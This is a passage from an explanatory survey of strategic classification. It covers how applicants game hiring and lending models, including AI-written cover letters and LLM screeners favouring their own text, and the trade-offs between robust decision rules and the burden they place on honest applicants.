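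The 19% figure describes a limiting case, though other researchers sometimes cite it as if it came from the platform's records. In the real data, employers still valued a good proposal more than half as much as before, so their actual losses of able workers may be smaller, at least over the period studied.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) covers 5.8 million applications from the same platform, for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. It measures tailoring by the overlap of important words between the letter and the job advertisement. After the drafting tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers could not tell which letters were written with the tool, so applicants who still tailored their own letters got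 less credit for it. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain the whole drop.

Employers began to rely more on workers' records. The correlation between employers' replies and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs on the platform, rose by 22%. This favours established workers over newcomers. Reputation is also a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that it and other visible facts explain only about 3% of the differences in ability.

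Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall numbers of interviews, hires or completed jobs. This is broadly consistent with the simulation, where total hiring falls by only 1.5% because the main change is in who gets the work, which totals don't show.

Careful use of AI may still help applicants. In Cui and colleagues' data, workers who spent more time than usual editing an AI draft received more offers. A typical increase in editing time was associated with a rise in the offer rate equal to two-thirds of its average. Editing may make a letter more convincing even if it reduces the overlap with the advertisement, or workers may spend more time editing when they already have a good chance.

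*Labor market signals* (2026) found in two field experiments that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not increase interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that matter little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

When AI makes application letters less costly to write, standing out can even cost able applicants more. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows this in a theoretical model, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose being recognised as able is worth 10, and each unit of quality in a letter costs a weak applicant 2 and an able one 1. The able applicant needs 5 units to deter imitation, because matching them would cost the weak applicant the full 10. Those units cost the able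 applicant 5. If AI cuts the unit cost to 0.5 for the weak applicant and 0.4 for the able one, the able applicant needs 20 units, at a cost of 8. Employers learn no more than before, even though the able applicant's cost has risen. Vaccari adds that AI companies can profit from this, because improving the tool for weaker applicants makes abler ones buy more of it.

### Better and worse writing tools

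Access to these tools is unequal. On Freelancer.com, the drafting tool came only with plans costing at least $8.95 a month. Cui and colleagues estimate that access raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, but the estimate is not robust.

A tool's advantage may also depend on which model the employer uses, because language models tend to rate their own writing highly. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools became common and had several models write their own versions. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting.

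DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own versions of résumés over those written by other models, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling the screener to ignore where a résumé came from or by adding the votes of smaller models.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when everyone uses AI. Eleven models wrote letters for 500 job-and-candidate pairs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the screening models had only the letter, the highest-scoring writer was 0.45 points above average and the lowest-scoring was 0.53 below. When they also had the CV, the top writer's lead shrank to 0.12. Strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points on their CVs alone. With the CV, the extra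 points that screening models gave their own letters were also few, at 0.22 or less.

Small differences can still decide close cases. In the worst combination, strong candidates used a model whose letters the screener rated poorly, moderate ones used a model it rated highly, and about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places. The two lowest-ranked writing models were small ones that people can run for free on a laptop. The newest model is not always the best choice, since GPT-4o-mini beat its successor GPT-5-mini when screeners saw only the letter, though it lost when they also saw the CV.

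Together, the two studies suggest that using no AI is a bigger handicap than using the wrong model. The comparison is loose, because Xu and colleagues tested résumés with older models, while Pagan and colleagues tested letters and included no human writing.

An employer could try to cancel out such differences by giving everyone access to the same tool. In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose that the employer run each submitted résumé through a language model and consider both versions. This gives applicants with poor tools a second chance and should add little for those who already used good ones. The rewriting must not add qualifications that the applicant never claimed. It also cannot restore what a cover letter used to show about its writer's effort.

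### When writing help reveals ability

Polishing can also make an application more accurate. An employer may mistake a good engineer who writes poor English for a poor engineer, and help with the letter can correct that mistake. Vaccari cites a study by Wiles and colleagues in which writing help from software that did not generate text made applicants more likely to be hired, with no evidence that employers were less satisfied.

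Experiments by Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernandez-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright found that AI can make experts either harder or easier to identify from their writing. According to Columbia Business School, more than 1,100 job candidates and entrepreneurs each produced four texts, two within their expertise and two outside it, with and without ChatGPT. Over 800 evaluators, including hiring managers and investors, then tried to identify the experts. Overall, AI made the evaluators 4% to 9% worse at this. But when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, AI mainly helped the experts explain themselves, and the evaluators became better at recognising them. In English-speaking countries, it mainly helped people who lacked the expertise.

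Letters on Freelancer.com became less informative, even though many of its workers live in countries where most people don't speak English as a first language, so the benefit might have been expected to dominate there. This is probably because employers on the platform had not valued good English. Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, employers valued signs that a worker had engaged with the particular job, while a combined score for clear English, professional tone and relevant skills made no detectable difference. Better language therefore added little, while AI made the signs of engagement easy to produce.

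Employers who can no longer rely on letters can ask for evidence that is harder to produce with AI. Dartmouth Tuck's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that Galdin's suggestions include live tests and hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Such tests take time on both sides, but unlike a greater reliance on work history, they give newcomers a chance to show what they can do. Dropping the letter might also spare applicants some effort, since *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) points out that required documents can burden applicants even when they contribute little to selection.

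## The case for building models that withstand gaming

A robust model stays accurate after applicants react to it. The main reason to build one is that gaming usually harms someone. In the running example, when the lender has money for only half of the applicants, 25 of every thousand applicants lose a loan to someone less likely to repay. People who refuse to game also lose out. At the cutoff of 0.65, the lender rejects an honest applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying but accepts a member of group A who games and has a 0.46 chance.

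Suppose the lender could rebuild its score, without losing accuracy, from features that cost applicants twice as much to change. Applicants could then raise their scores only half as much, and the cutoff would fall to 0.575. The honest applicant at 0.6 would get the loan, and both the number of displaced applicants and the total spending on gaming would halve. The lender can't achieve this by choosing a different cutoff, because the number of loans determines the cutoff.

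In public programmes such as Colombia's subsidised health insurance and Medicare Advantage, taxpayers and the intended beneficiaries bear the loss.

Gaming can also cause losses before an institution can retrain its model. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe a scam artist who spent months studying a digital lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. They expect planning for gaming to be most useful when the stakes are high, when a rule can't stay secret or when updating it is slow. If a rule still works once people know it, the institution can also tell applicants how it judges them, which may help it keep their trust.

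### Setting the cutoff in advance

Hardt and colleagues' approach is to allow for applicants' best responses when choosing the rule. For a lender with enough money for every loan it wants to make, the calculation is short. The best cutoff is 0.7 for group A alone and 0.6 for group B alone, so an announced cutoff of c gives an average accuracy of

0.75 − ½[(c − 0.7)² + (c − 0.6)²].

Average accuracy is highest at c = 0.65, where it is 74.75%, compared with 72.5% at the naive cutoff of 0.5. At the higher cutoff, the lender makes 150 fewer loans per thousand applicants. Borrowers would have defaulted on about 86 of these and repaid about 64. The people it now refuses include some deserving members of group B, a problem that the next section examines.

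A lender that repeatedly retrains its model ends up with a cutoff of about 0.58, where accuracy is 74.3%. A lender that plans ahead for gaming is less than half a percentage point more accurate, but it also avoids the rounds of defaults from which the retraining lender has to learn.

The search becomes much harder with many features. Björkegren and colleagues note that Hardt and colleagues showed finding a near-optimal rule to be NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Hardt and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm for certain kinds of manipulation cost.

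### Training on simulated responses

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, build applicants' reactions into the training itself. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a past applicant's original record and the current version of the model.
2. Work out what record this applicant would submit to that model, given the manipulation cost.
3. Compare the model's decision on the altered record with the true outcome.
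4. Adjust the model to reduce the error, and repeat for all applicants until it stops improving.

The fourth step is difficult because training algorithms rely on slopes. They measure how the error changes when a weight changes slightly, then move the weight in the direction that reduces the error. An applicant's best response rarely provides a useful slope, because a small change in the model usually has no effect on whether the applicant games, but occasionally changes that choice abruptly. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the yes-or-no decision with a smooth S-shaped curve. They then solve an approximate version of the applicant's problem, whose solution changes gradually with the weights.

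The method requires the score to be linear in the features that applicants can change, but the other features can pass through a neural network. A lender could make the score linear in card balances and use a network for the age of the oldest account. The restriction also prevents the islands described earlier, small regions that a complex model accepts and many applicants can reach, from forming along the linear features. The lender keeps much of the network's expressivity for features that are hard to game.

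### Less weight on what is easy to change

An institution can also adjust how much each feature counts. Ordinary regression chooses weights by how well each feature predicted the outcome in the past. Björkegren and colleagues also account for how hard each feature is to change. In their model, changing a feature by d takes ½kd² of effort, where k measures how hard the change is for that person. If the feature has weight β, so that each unit brings a benefit of β, the person's best response is to change it by β/k, and halving the weight halves the gaming.

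If k were the same for everyone, all records would shift by the same amount and the institution could simply subtract it. The damage comes from differences in k, because a high value may then belong to a good applicant or to a good gamer. Suppose a feature equals the outcome exactly as long as nobody games, and both the feature and 1/k have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated. After the institution subtracts the average shift, the expected squared error is

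(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The naive weight of 1 gives an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the feature. A weight of 0.59 cuts the error to 0.29. Dropping the feature here would lose a useful predictor, although institutions often deal with gaming by dropping the features that are easiest to change.

In a simulation with three features, Björkegren and colleagues found that the squared error of an ordinary regression rose from 0.25 on past data to about 4,200 once people gamed it. Retraining the regression produced two kinds of bad rule in alternation. A robust rule, designed to withstand gaming, had an error of 6.9. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show how large the effect can be, and without gaming the robust rule would have been far less accurate than the regression.

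In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) apply the same principle when manipulation costs are known. They evaluate each candidate set of weights on the data that applicants would produce in response to it.

Sometimes an easily changed feature deserves more weight. If the applicants an institution wants are also the ones who find the change easiest, then making the change is some evidence that an applicant is one of them. Tailored cover letters provided this kind of evidence before AI could write them.

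### Leaving borderline cases to chance

A randomised rule removes the incentive to game by giving borderline applicants a chance of approval instead of a definite answer. Alhanouti and colleagues name Braverman and Garg (2020) among the researchers who have proposed such rules. In the running example, suppose the chance of approval rises linearly from 0% at a score of 0.4 to 100% at 0.6. Raising a score by 0.01 then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a loan. That increase is worth 0.05, but it costs a member of group A 0.05 and a member of group B 0.10. Nobody gains by gaming, so everyone can submit their true score.

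Accuracy is about 74.7%, almost the same as with the fixed cutoff of 0.65, and the lender again approves half of all applicants. On average, 25 deserving applicants in every thousand still lose out to less deserving ones, but they now come at random from both groups, whereas with the fixed cutoff they all come from group B. Applicants also spend nothing on gaming.

The lender must draw the cutoff after people apply, because applicants will game any cutoff announced beforehand. It must also keep its promise to draw at random, even though it will be tempted to use a fixed cutoff of 0.5, which would be more accurate once nobody is gaming their record. The scheme would also fail if applicants could reapply until they got a lucky draw.

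Small errors in estimating costs can also make the approval rule fail. If gaming costs group A 20% less than the lender believes, everyone in that group with a score of 0.35 or more gains by moving up to 0.6, where approval is certain. If the chance of approval rose more gradually, between scores of 0.3 and 0.7, the rule would still prevent gaming even if costs were half the estimate, and its accuracy would be 73.7%.

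*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* objects that randomness undermines a main goal of transparency, which is for people to know how an institution evaluates them. Publishing the probabilities answers part of this objection, but applicants may still resent being rejected by chance.

### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* is the 2020 version of a study that tested robust rules on real people. In the later version, Björkegren and colleagues report results from 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each installed an app that recorded more than a thousand facts about their phone use, such as how many calls and texts they made. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which turn such data into credit scores. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers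 from lending money, so they paid people according to traits, such as income or intelligence, that they predicted from phone use. They knew the true traits from surveys and tests.

Participants received a new task each week. In some weeks they earned a flat payment and could use their phones as usual, which revealed their natural behaviour. In others they earned money for changing one habit, for example 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers varied the habit and the rate at random, and sometimes deducted money for each action instead. The more a habit changed for a given reward, the lower its manipulation cost.

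Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during working hours, though the estimate for texts is imprecise. People also differed in gaming ability, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

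In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, high earners. Participants were randomly assigned a naive or a robust rule, and whether they could see it was also random. The naive rules came from LASSO, a common form of regression that drops weak predictors. Every rule used at most three features so that people could read it on a small screen. Participants who could see their rule got a formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders.

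The naive rule for income paid 0.63 cents per outgoing call and 0.07 cents per text received, and deducted 0.40 cents per text sent. The robust rule paid 0.54 cents per outgoing call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text sent. It left out texts received and deducted 0.12 cents per evening text, because evening texts are somewhat harder to manipulate.

The table shows the typical error across all the traits, which is the gap between what people received and what they were entitled to based on their true trait. The predictions come from the researchers' own model of gaming.

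| | Naive rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, no gaming | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Measured, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Predicted, rule shown | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Measured, rule shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When people could see the rules, the robust rules had 11% less error than the naive ones, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.021). The naive rules had 23% more error when people could see them than when they were hidden. The robust rules, when visible, had only 9% more error than the hidden naive rules. For income alone, the robust rule also did better than the naive one, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.495).

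The predictions behind these gains were rough, with typical errors larger than the average payments of about $3.50 to $4. Phone data explained under 3% of the differences in income or intelligence, so before any gaming, paying everyone the same amount would have been only about 1% less accurate for those traits than a naive rule. A rule could therefore do well on those traits by relying less on the data. The results also include traits that phone use predicts much better, such as overall phone activity, where relying less on the data would reduce accuracy more.

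The experiment gave people only a few months to learn, but the researchers partly made up for this. According to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, they held focus groups to find the best ways of changing each habit and discussed such methods with every participant at the start.

### How people really respond

Gaming did much less damage in Kenya than the theory predicted. The robust rules had a measured advantage of $0.51, compared with a predicted $3.76. Nearly all of the difference came from the naive rules, which people exploited less than they could have. People who saw a rule changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction about three-quarters of the time. Those who knew only the target, such as looking like a high earner, did so 38.5% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random.

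*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that even people who know a rule may not respond to it perfectly. If they did, few or no applicants would score just below a cutoff and many would score exactly at it, as in the running example. Real scores often show no such pattern. Many American lenders used a FICO score of 620 as the cutoff for prime-rate loans, yet the distribution of scores in 2003 was smooth around that point. The distribution of restaurant ratings on Yelp shows no significant jump where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though owners could post fake reviews.

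New York's school exit exams showed a jump at the pass mark, but teachers caused it by adjusting grades, and it disappeared after the grading reforms of 2012. The jump in Colombia's poverty scores fits the same pattern, because the officials who knew the formula also controlled the answers. The credit example is weaker evidence because, as Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge, lenders use different cutoffs and consider other information, which would blur any jump.

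These imperfect responses also disrupt retraining. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if some randomly chosen share of people, however small, never games, the usual stable rules cease to exist. In the running example with only group A, retraining stopped at a cutoff of 0.6, where the crowd at the cutoff repaid half the time. If a few people don't game, the lender sees honest applicants between 0.5 and 0.6 who are likely to repay, so it lowers the cutoff to 0.5. Gamers then gather at 0.5 and repay only 40% of the time, so the lender raises the cutoff again and the cycle repeats.

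Instead of assuming that applicants game a rule perfectly, model designers can assume that each applicant responds to a slightly wrong version of it. Responses then vary smoothly with the rule, and stable rules exist again. In simulations of this approach, the best cutoff was lower when applicants made larger errors. A lender that assumes perfect gaming would therefore set its cutoff too high.

Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study people who misjudge how much each feature counts, and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. Their user studies support the idea that people respond this way. In their theory, these mistakes can help or harm the institution using the model.

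The running example suggests one reason. At the naive cutoff of 0.5, everyone who games has less than an even chance of repaying, so the lender benefits when their gaming fails. At a cutoff of 0.65, many applicants with better than even chances must also raise their scores to get a loan. Whenever one of them fails to do so, the lender loses a borrower who would probably have repaid.

Advice from language models may bring people closer to the theoretical best response. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admission. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 advised each applicant on how to divide their effort between features such as education and the number of credit lines. The language models had no access to the decision rule, but their advice raised scores by about as much as the theoretical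 response in most settings. In two settings, GPT-5's advice raised scores more. This is possible because the theoretical applicants rely on a rough estimate of the rule and stop when the benefit of more effort no longer justifies it.

The models also spread effort more evenly and varied it more from person to person. All the applicants were simulated and followed the advice exactly, which real people might not do. But if good advice is available to anyone who asks, institutions can't rely as much on applicants' ignorance, which strengthens the case for robust models.

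### When the institution misjudges gaming

How well a robust rule works depends on how accurately the lender estimates the amount of gaming. The table compares the naive cutoff of 0.50 with the robust cutoff of 0.65 when that estimate is wrong. It assumes that people who game and people who don't are equally likely to repay.

| What applicants really do | Accuracy at 0.50 | Accuracy at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
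| All game, at half the estimated cost | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| All game, at the estimated cost | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| All game, at twice the estimated cost | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Half game, at the estimated cost | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| A quarter game, at the estimated cost | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Nobody games | 75.0% | 72.8% |

The lender raised its cutoff by 0.15 because it expected gaming to lower the effective cutoff by that much on average. This robust cutoff is more accurate than the naive one as long as the real average is above 0.075, half of what the lender expected. If people game more than expected, the robust cutoff loses accuracy but is still better than the naive one. If the real average is below 0.075, the lender would have done better to ignore gaming. This is a practical risk, since the Kenyan participants gamed the naive rules only to a limited extent.

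A rough estimate of what it costs applicants to change their features can still be much better than none. In a simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, the institution assumed these costs were twice their true size and overlooked that changing one feature can affect the cost of changing another. Its robust rule had a squared error of 10.8, compared with 1.9 when it knew the costs and nearly 4,000 for an ordinary regression. Two rounds of retraining reduced the error to 2.5. However, the researchers had again picked an example in which standard methods fail badly.

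Few institutions could run an experiment like the one in Kenya to measure the costs of changing behavior, so Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would change their phone habits for money. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers report how rules built on the guesses would perform. For the features in those rules, guessed costs ranged only from 3.8 to 5.9, while the measured costs differed by a factor of about a hundred. Using guessed costs still gave about four-fifths of the predicted benefit of using measured costs when the rule predicted income, but none when it predicted intelligence, where even measured costs helped little. The calculation uses the same model that overestimated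 how much people would exploit naive rules, so the real benefit may be smaller.

If the institution can name a range of plausible costs of gaming, Levanon and Rosenfeld propose choosing the model whose highest error over that range is lowest. This protects against heavy gaming, but the range has to include the true cost, and a very wide range will make the model overly cautious. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* proves that for any non-linear rule, some linear rule gives the institution at least as good a guarantee, which is a reason to keep such models simple. But finding the best linear rule is NP-hard in general, and a rule with the best guarantee may not be the most accurate under ordinary conditions.

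An institution's own decisions can also change how hard it is for applicants to game its model, as happened when colleges dropped admissions tests. Alhanouti and colleagues propose a way for a college to plan for this over two years. In the first year, the college chooses how much weight to give test scores and extracurricular activities, knowing that its choice will affect how hard gaming is the following year but not by exactly how much. It picks the weights that minimise the first year's error plus the worst error it considers possible in the second. It can choose new weights once it knows how hard gaming has become.

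The comparison is with a college that accounts for gaming but ignores its own effect on future costs. The simulated applicants are based on real statistics on test scores and activities, and the table gives averages per 100 applicants.

| | Plans for changing costs | Ignores changing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, year 1 | 26.8 | 25.9 |
| Wrong decisions, year 2 | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Applicants who game, year 1 | 37.0 | 33.8 |
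| Applicants who game, year 2 | 2.5 | 18.3 |

The college that planned ahead made slightly more errors in the first year and far fewer in the second, mainly because its first-year weights made later gaming harder. However, more of its qualified applicants had to game in the first year. The researchers chose how the weights would affect the difficulty of future gaming, guided by evidence on admissions. A real college would have to estimate that effect, and if it got the direction wrong, its weights could make gaming easier the following year.

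## The case against: what robustness costs honest applicants

The robust cutoff of 0.65 makes the lender more accurate, but some of the burden falls on people it would have approved anyway. Under the naive cutoff of 0.5, an applicant with a 0.6 chance of repaying gets a loan without doing anything. Under the robust cutoff, the same person has to spend 0.25 in group A or 0.50 in group B to get a loan worth 1. Milli and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, any accuracy an institution gains over the naive rule raises the amount that deserving applicants must spend to be approved.

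### Social burden

This cost, called the social burden, is the average that deserving applicants must bear to get accepted. "Deserving" here means that their true outcome is good, such as borrowers who will repay. This group differs from the applicants with at least an even chance of a good outcome. A borrower with a 0.2 chance of repaying who would have repaid counts as deserving, and one with a 0.8 chance who would have defaulted does not, though no lender could have identified either in advance.

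The burden of a rule f is the average, over deserving applicants, of

min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1,

the cost of the cheapest change that wins approval. In an earlier version of the paper, Milli and colleagues explain that this average mixes two kinds of cost. Some deserving applicants pay and get in. For others the price exceeds the value of approval, so they pay nothing and stay out, and the burden still counts the full price that kept them out.

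In the running example, the burden at a cutoff of t is kt³/3, where k is the cost of raising a score by one unit. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.65 increases the burden from 0.21 to 0.46 in group A and from 0.42 to 0.92 in group B. In return, the lender gains 2.25 points of accuracy.

On average, good borrowers in group B spend only about 6% of a loan's value on their scores, even though their burden is 0.92, because most of those who would have to spend a lot give up. The harm comes mainly from refusals. The share of good borrowers who get no loan rises from 16% to 30% in group B and from 9% to 20% in group A.

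Applicants spend the same total on gaming at both cutoffs, 75 loans' worth per thousand applicants. At a cutoff of 0.5, all of that spending comes from applicants with less than an even chance of repaying. At 0.65, about 70% of it comes from applicants with an even chance or better, who would have got their loans under the naive rule without spending anything on gaming.

### Why accuracy and burden rise together

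The theorem of Milli and colleagues assumes that the cost of switching records depends only on the records' outcome likelihoods. A record's outcome likelihood is the share of people with that record, before anyone games, who repay. Moving to a record with a higher likelihood costs more the further an applicant has to go, and moving to one with an equal or lower likelihood costs nothing.

1. Every rule works like a cutoff. Of all the records a rule accepts, the one with the lowest likelihood is the cheapest for anyone to reach. Applicants who want to change their record can all aim for it, so the rule ends up accepting exactly the people who can afford to get there. A cutoff at that likelihood would accept the same people at the same cost.
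2. Beating the naive rule takes a higher cutoff. Once people game a cutoff of 0.5, it already admits everyone with at least an even chance, along with some who have less. Lowering it would only admit more of the latter. Any rule that is more accurate must therefore correspond to a cutoff above 0.5.
3. A higher cutoff raises the burden. It makes approval cheaper for nobody. If accuracy has changed, some people who could afford the old cutoff cannot afford the new one. Some of them would have repaid, since the proof assumes that every record has some chance of a good outcome, so the average cost to deserving applicants goes up.

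The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. In an extreme case from Levanon and Rosenfeld, a good and a bad applicant have almost identical scores. A cutoff can separate them only if it is so high that reaching it is barely worthwhile for the good applicant and not quite worthwhile for the bad one. The decisions are then perfect, but reaching the cutoff uses up nearly all the value of approval to the good applicant.

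The argument depends mostly on its first step, which is also the easiest to dispute. That step assumes that all records that look equally creditworthy are equally hard to reach, which rules out shortcuts. Piggybacking is a shortcut, since a borrower can rent the appearance of a long credit history with far less effort than it takes to build one. A lender that gives rented accounts less weight can become more accurate without demanding more of borrowers who have long histories of their own. The theorem is most convincing where applicants have no easy tricks and the institution can only raise or lower its threshold.

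### Why the gap between groups widens

The social gap is the burden on a disadvantaged group minus the burden on an advantaged one. Milli and colleagues prove that in two situations this gap widens as the cutoff rises.

In one case, both groups face the same costs, but deserving members of group B tend to have lower scores. Suppose 60% of them fall short of the cutoff, compared with 40% of deserving members of group A. If each unit of score costs 5 to gain, raising the cutoff by 0.01 adds 0.05 to the cost for everyone below it. The average burden rises by 0.03 in group B and 0.02 in group A, so the gap grows by 0.01. The proof adds up such steps and works for any cost function in which the advantage of a higher starting score doesn't shrink as the cutoff rises.

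Scores can understate one group's merit even when both groups are equally qualified. Milli and colleagues give the example of grammatical errors in job applications. Among native speakers, errors may indicate carelessness. Non-native speakers also make them because they are writing in a second language, so a model that penalises errors gives lower scores to careful applicants from this group.

In the other situation, the groups have the same scores but different costs, as in Hu and colleagues' model. If every change costs group B κ times as much, the gap is

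(κ − 1) × the burden on group A.

In the running example κ is 2, so the gap equals group A's burden and grows from 0.21 to 0.46. But the ratio stays the same, because group B's burden is twice group A's at every cutoff.

The size of the increase also depends on the measure. An alternative to the burden is what good borrowers end up with, counting 1 for a loan and subtracting what they spent. By that measure, group B trails group A by 0.040 at the naive cutoff and 0.055 at the robust one, a much smaller change than in the burden. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the gap need not grow at all by this measure, but they prefer the burden because it doesn't depend on how people really respond.

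### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues illustrated the theory with a sample of 301,536 FICO credit scores from the United States. They compared Black and white borrowers and took 58, on a scale of 0 to 100, as the usual cutoff for prime-rate loans.

The data are more than twenty years old. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) first assembled them, using records that the credit bureau TransUnion supplied for 301,536 people as of 30 June 2003. About 20% of these people had no score. The scores came from TransUnion's own model, and the Federal Reserve converted them to ranks, so a score of 58 means a person ranks above 58% of the scored population. The average was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people and 25.6 for Black people.

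Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid also tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They then assumed that each extra point costs everyone the same fixed amount, and calculated the social gap for cutoffs from 0 to 100. The gap grew with the cutoff for every cost they tried. When they instead assumed that points cost Black borrowers more, partly because a persistent wage gap makes it harder for them to pay down debt, the social gap grew faster.

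The difference in scores is real, but the costs of raising them are assumed, since nobody measured what borrowers spend to do so or whether Black borrowers spend more. If scores differ in this way and each point costs a fixed amount, a growing gap follows by arithmetic. The study therefore shows that one condition of the theorem holds in real data, but it doesn't test the theorem's prediction. The fixed cost per point is also doubtful, because in the Federal Reserve's simulation of piggybacking, adding the same account raised scores far more for people with few accounts than for the average person.

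### Stopping between the extremes

Milli and colleagues recommend that institutions still account for gaming, but with a cutoff between the naive and the robust one, chosen according to how much the burden matters in the case at hand.

| Cutoff | Accuracy | Burden on group A | Burden on group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 72.5% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.55 | 73.75% | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| 0.60 | 74.5% | 0.36 | 0.72 |
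| 0.65 | 74.75% | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Raising the cutoff to 0.6 gains 2 of the 2.25 points of accuracy and adds about 60% of the extra burden. The last step, from 0.6 to 0.65, gains a quarter of a point and adds more burden than either earlier step. Accuracy levels off near its peak while the burden keeps rising, so a lender that gives the burden any weight should set the cutoff below 0.65.

If the lender counts an average burden of 1 as equal to 3.7 points of accuracy, its best cutoff is 0.6. The naive cutoff of 0.5 is best only if the lender counts that burden as equal to 16 points or more.

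The institution can also start near the naive cutoff and raise it as gaming spreads. Milli and colleagues suggest this because applicants take time to learn how a new model works.

Nash equilibria, the rules that retraining leaves unchanged, provide another argument for lower cutoffs. Milli and colleagues prove that these equilibria form a range with the robust cutoff at the top, so every other equilibrium has a lower burden. For a lender that serves only group A, the range runs from 0.6, where retraining stopped, to 0.7. At 0.6 the burden is 0.36, compared with 0.57 at 0.7, and accuracy is one point lower.

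This argument is fragile. Its proof assumes that everyone has the same costs. With both groups in the pool, the range shrinks to between 0.58 and 0.60 and no longer includes the robust cutoff of 0.65. At 0.65, the lender would see that some refused members of group B have better than even chances and would want to lower the cutoff. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that these equilibria disappear if even a small random share of applicants never games.

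Their own objection to the standard robust cutoff is more serious, because it doesn't require the institution to give up any accuracy. They consider every way applicants might behave in which nobody spends more than approval is worth and a lower cutoff never turns an approval into a refusal. Under mild further conditions, assuming that everyone games perfectly produces the highest "best" cutoff, and so the highest burden.

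If a random half of the applicants in the running example game the model, the most accurate cutoff is 0.575, with an accuracy of 74.3%. A lender that expects everyone to game and chooses 0.65 gets 73.8%, and it raises the burden from 0.32 to 0.46 in group A and from 0.63 to 0.92 in group B. Some of the harm that seems to come from robustness may therefore come from overestimating how much people game.

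### Building the burden into training

An institution that judges applicants on many features can do more than move a cutoff. Levanon and Rosenfeld add a penalty to the training objective, equal to the total burden that deserving applicants must bear to get in, multiplied by a weight. A weight of zero gives the usual robust model, and larger weights favour models that are easier on applicants.

The researchers tested this on records of credit-card spending and defaults, with simulated responses. A mild penalty reduced the burden considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, because two models can be about equally accurate but require very different things of applicants. For example, a university might get nearly the same predictions with or without an admissions test that costs each applicant hundreds of dollars. However, the training method requires figures for how burdensome each change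 is, and in this experiment the researchers supplied them.

*Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (Lechner and Urner, 2022) treats forcing applicants to game the model as an error in itself. Its measure counts an error when the model misjudges an applicant's original record, and also when a refused applicant could change that record enough to be accepted, whether or not they deserve to be.

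They illustrate it with four possible scores, where applicants at 1 and 2 are undeserving, those at 3 and 4 are deserving, and anyone can move up by one. A cutoff of 4 gives perfect decisions after gaming, but everyone at 3 has to move up to be accepted. With a cutoff of 3, they don't have to move, but everyone at 2 can get in. If there are 100 people at 2 and 300 at 3, the cutoff of 3 is better under the new measure, because admitting the 100 undeserving applicants counts as 100 errors, while making the 300 deserving ones move counts as 300. If the numbers are reversed, 4 is better. Maximizing only accuracy after gaming leads to a cutoff of 4 in both cases.

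In the running example, the measure gives a cutoff of 0.575, halfway between the naive and robust cutoffs. Its weakness is that it ignores the size of each harm, so a deserving applicant who spends a few minutes on a form counts as much as a borrower who defaults.

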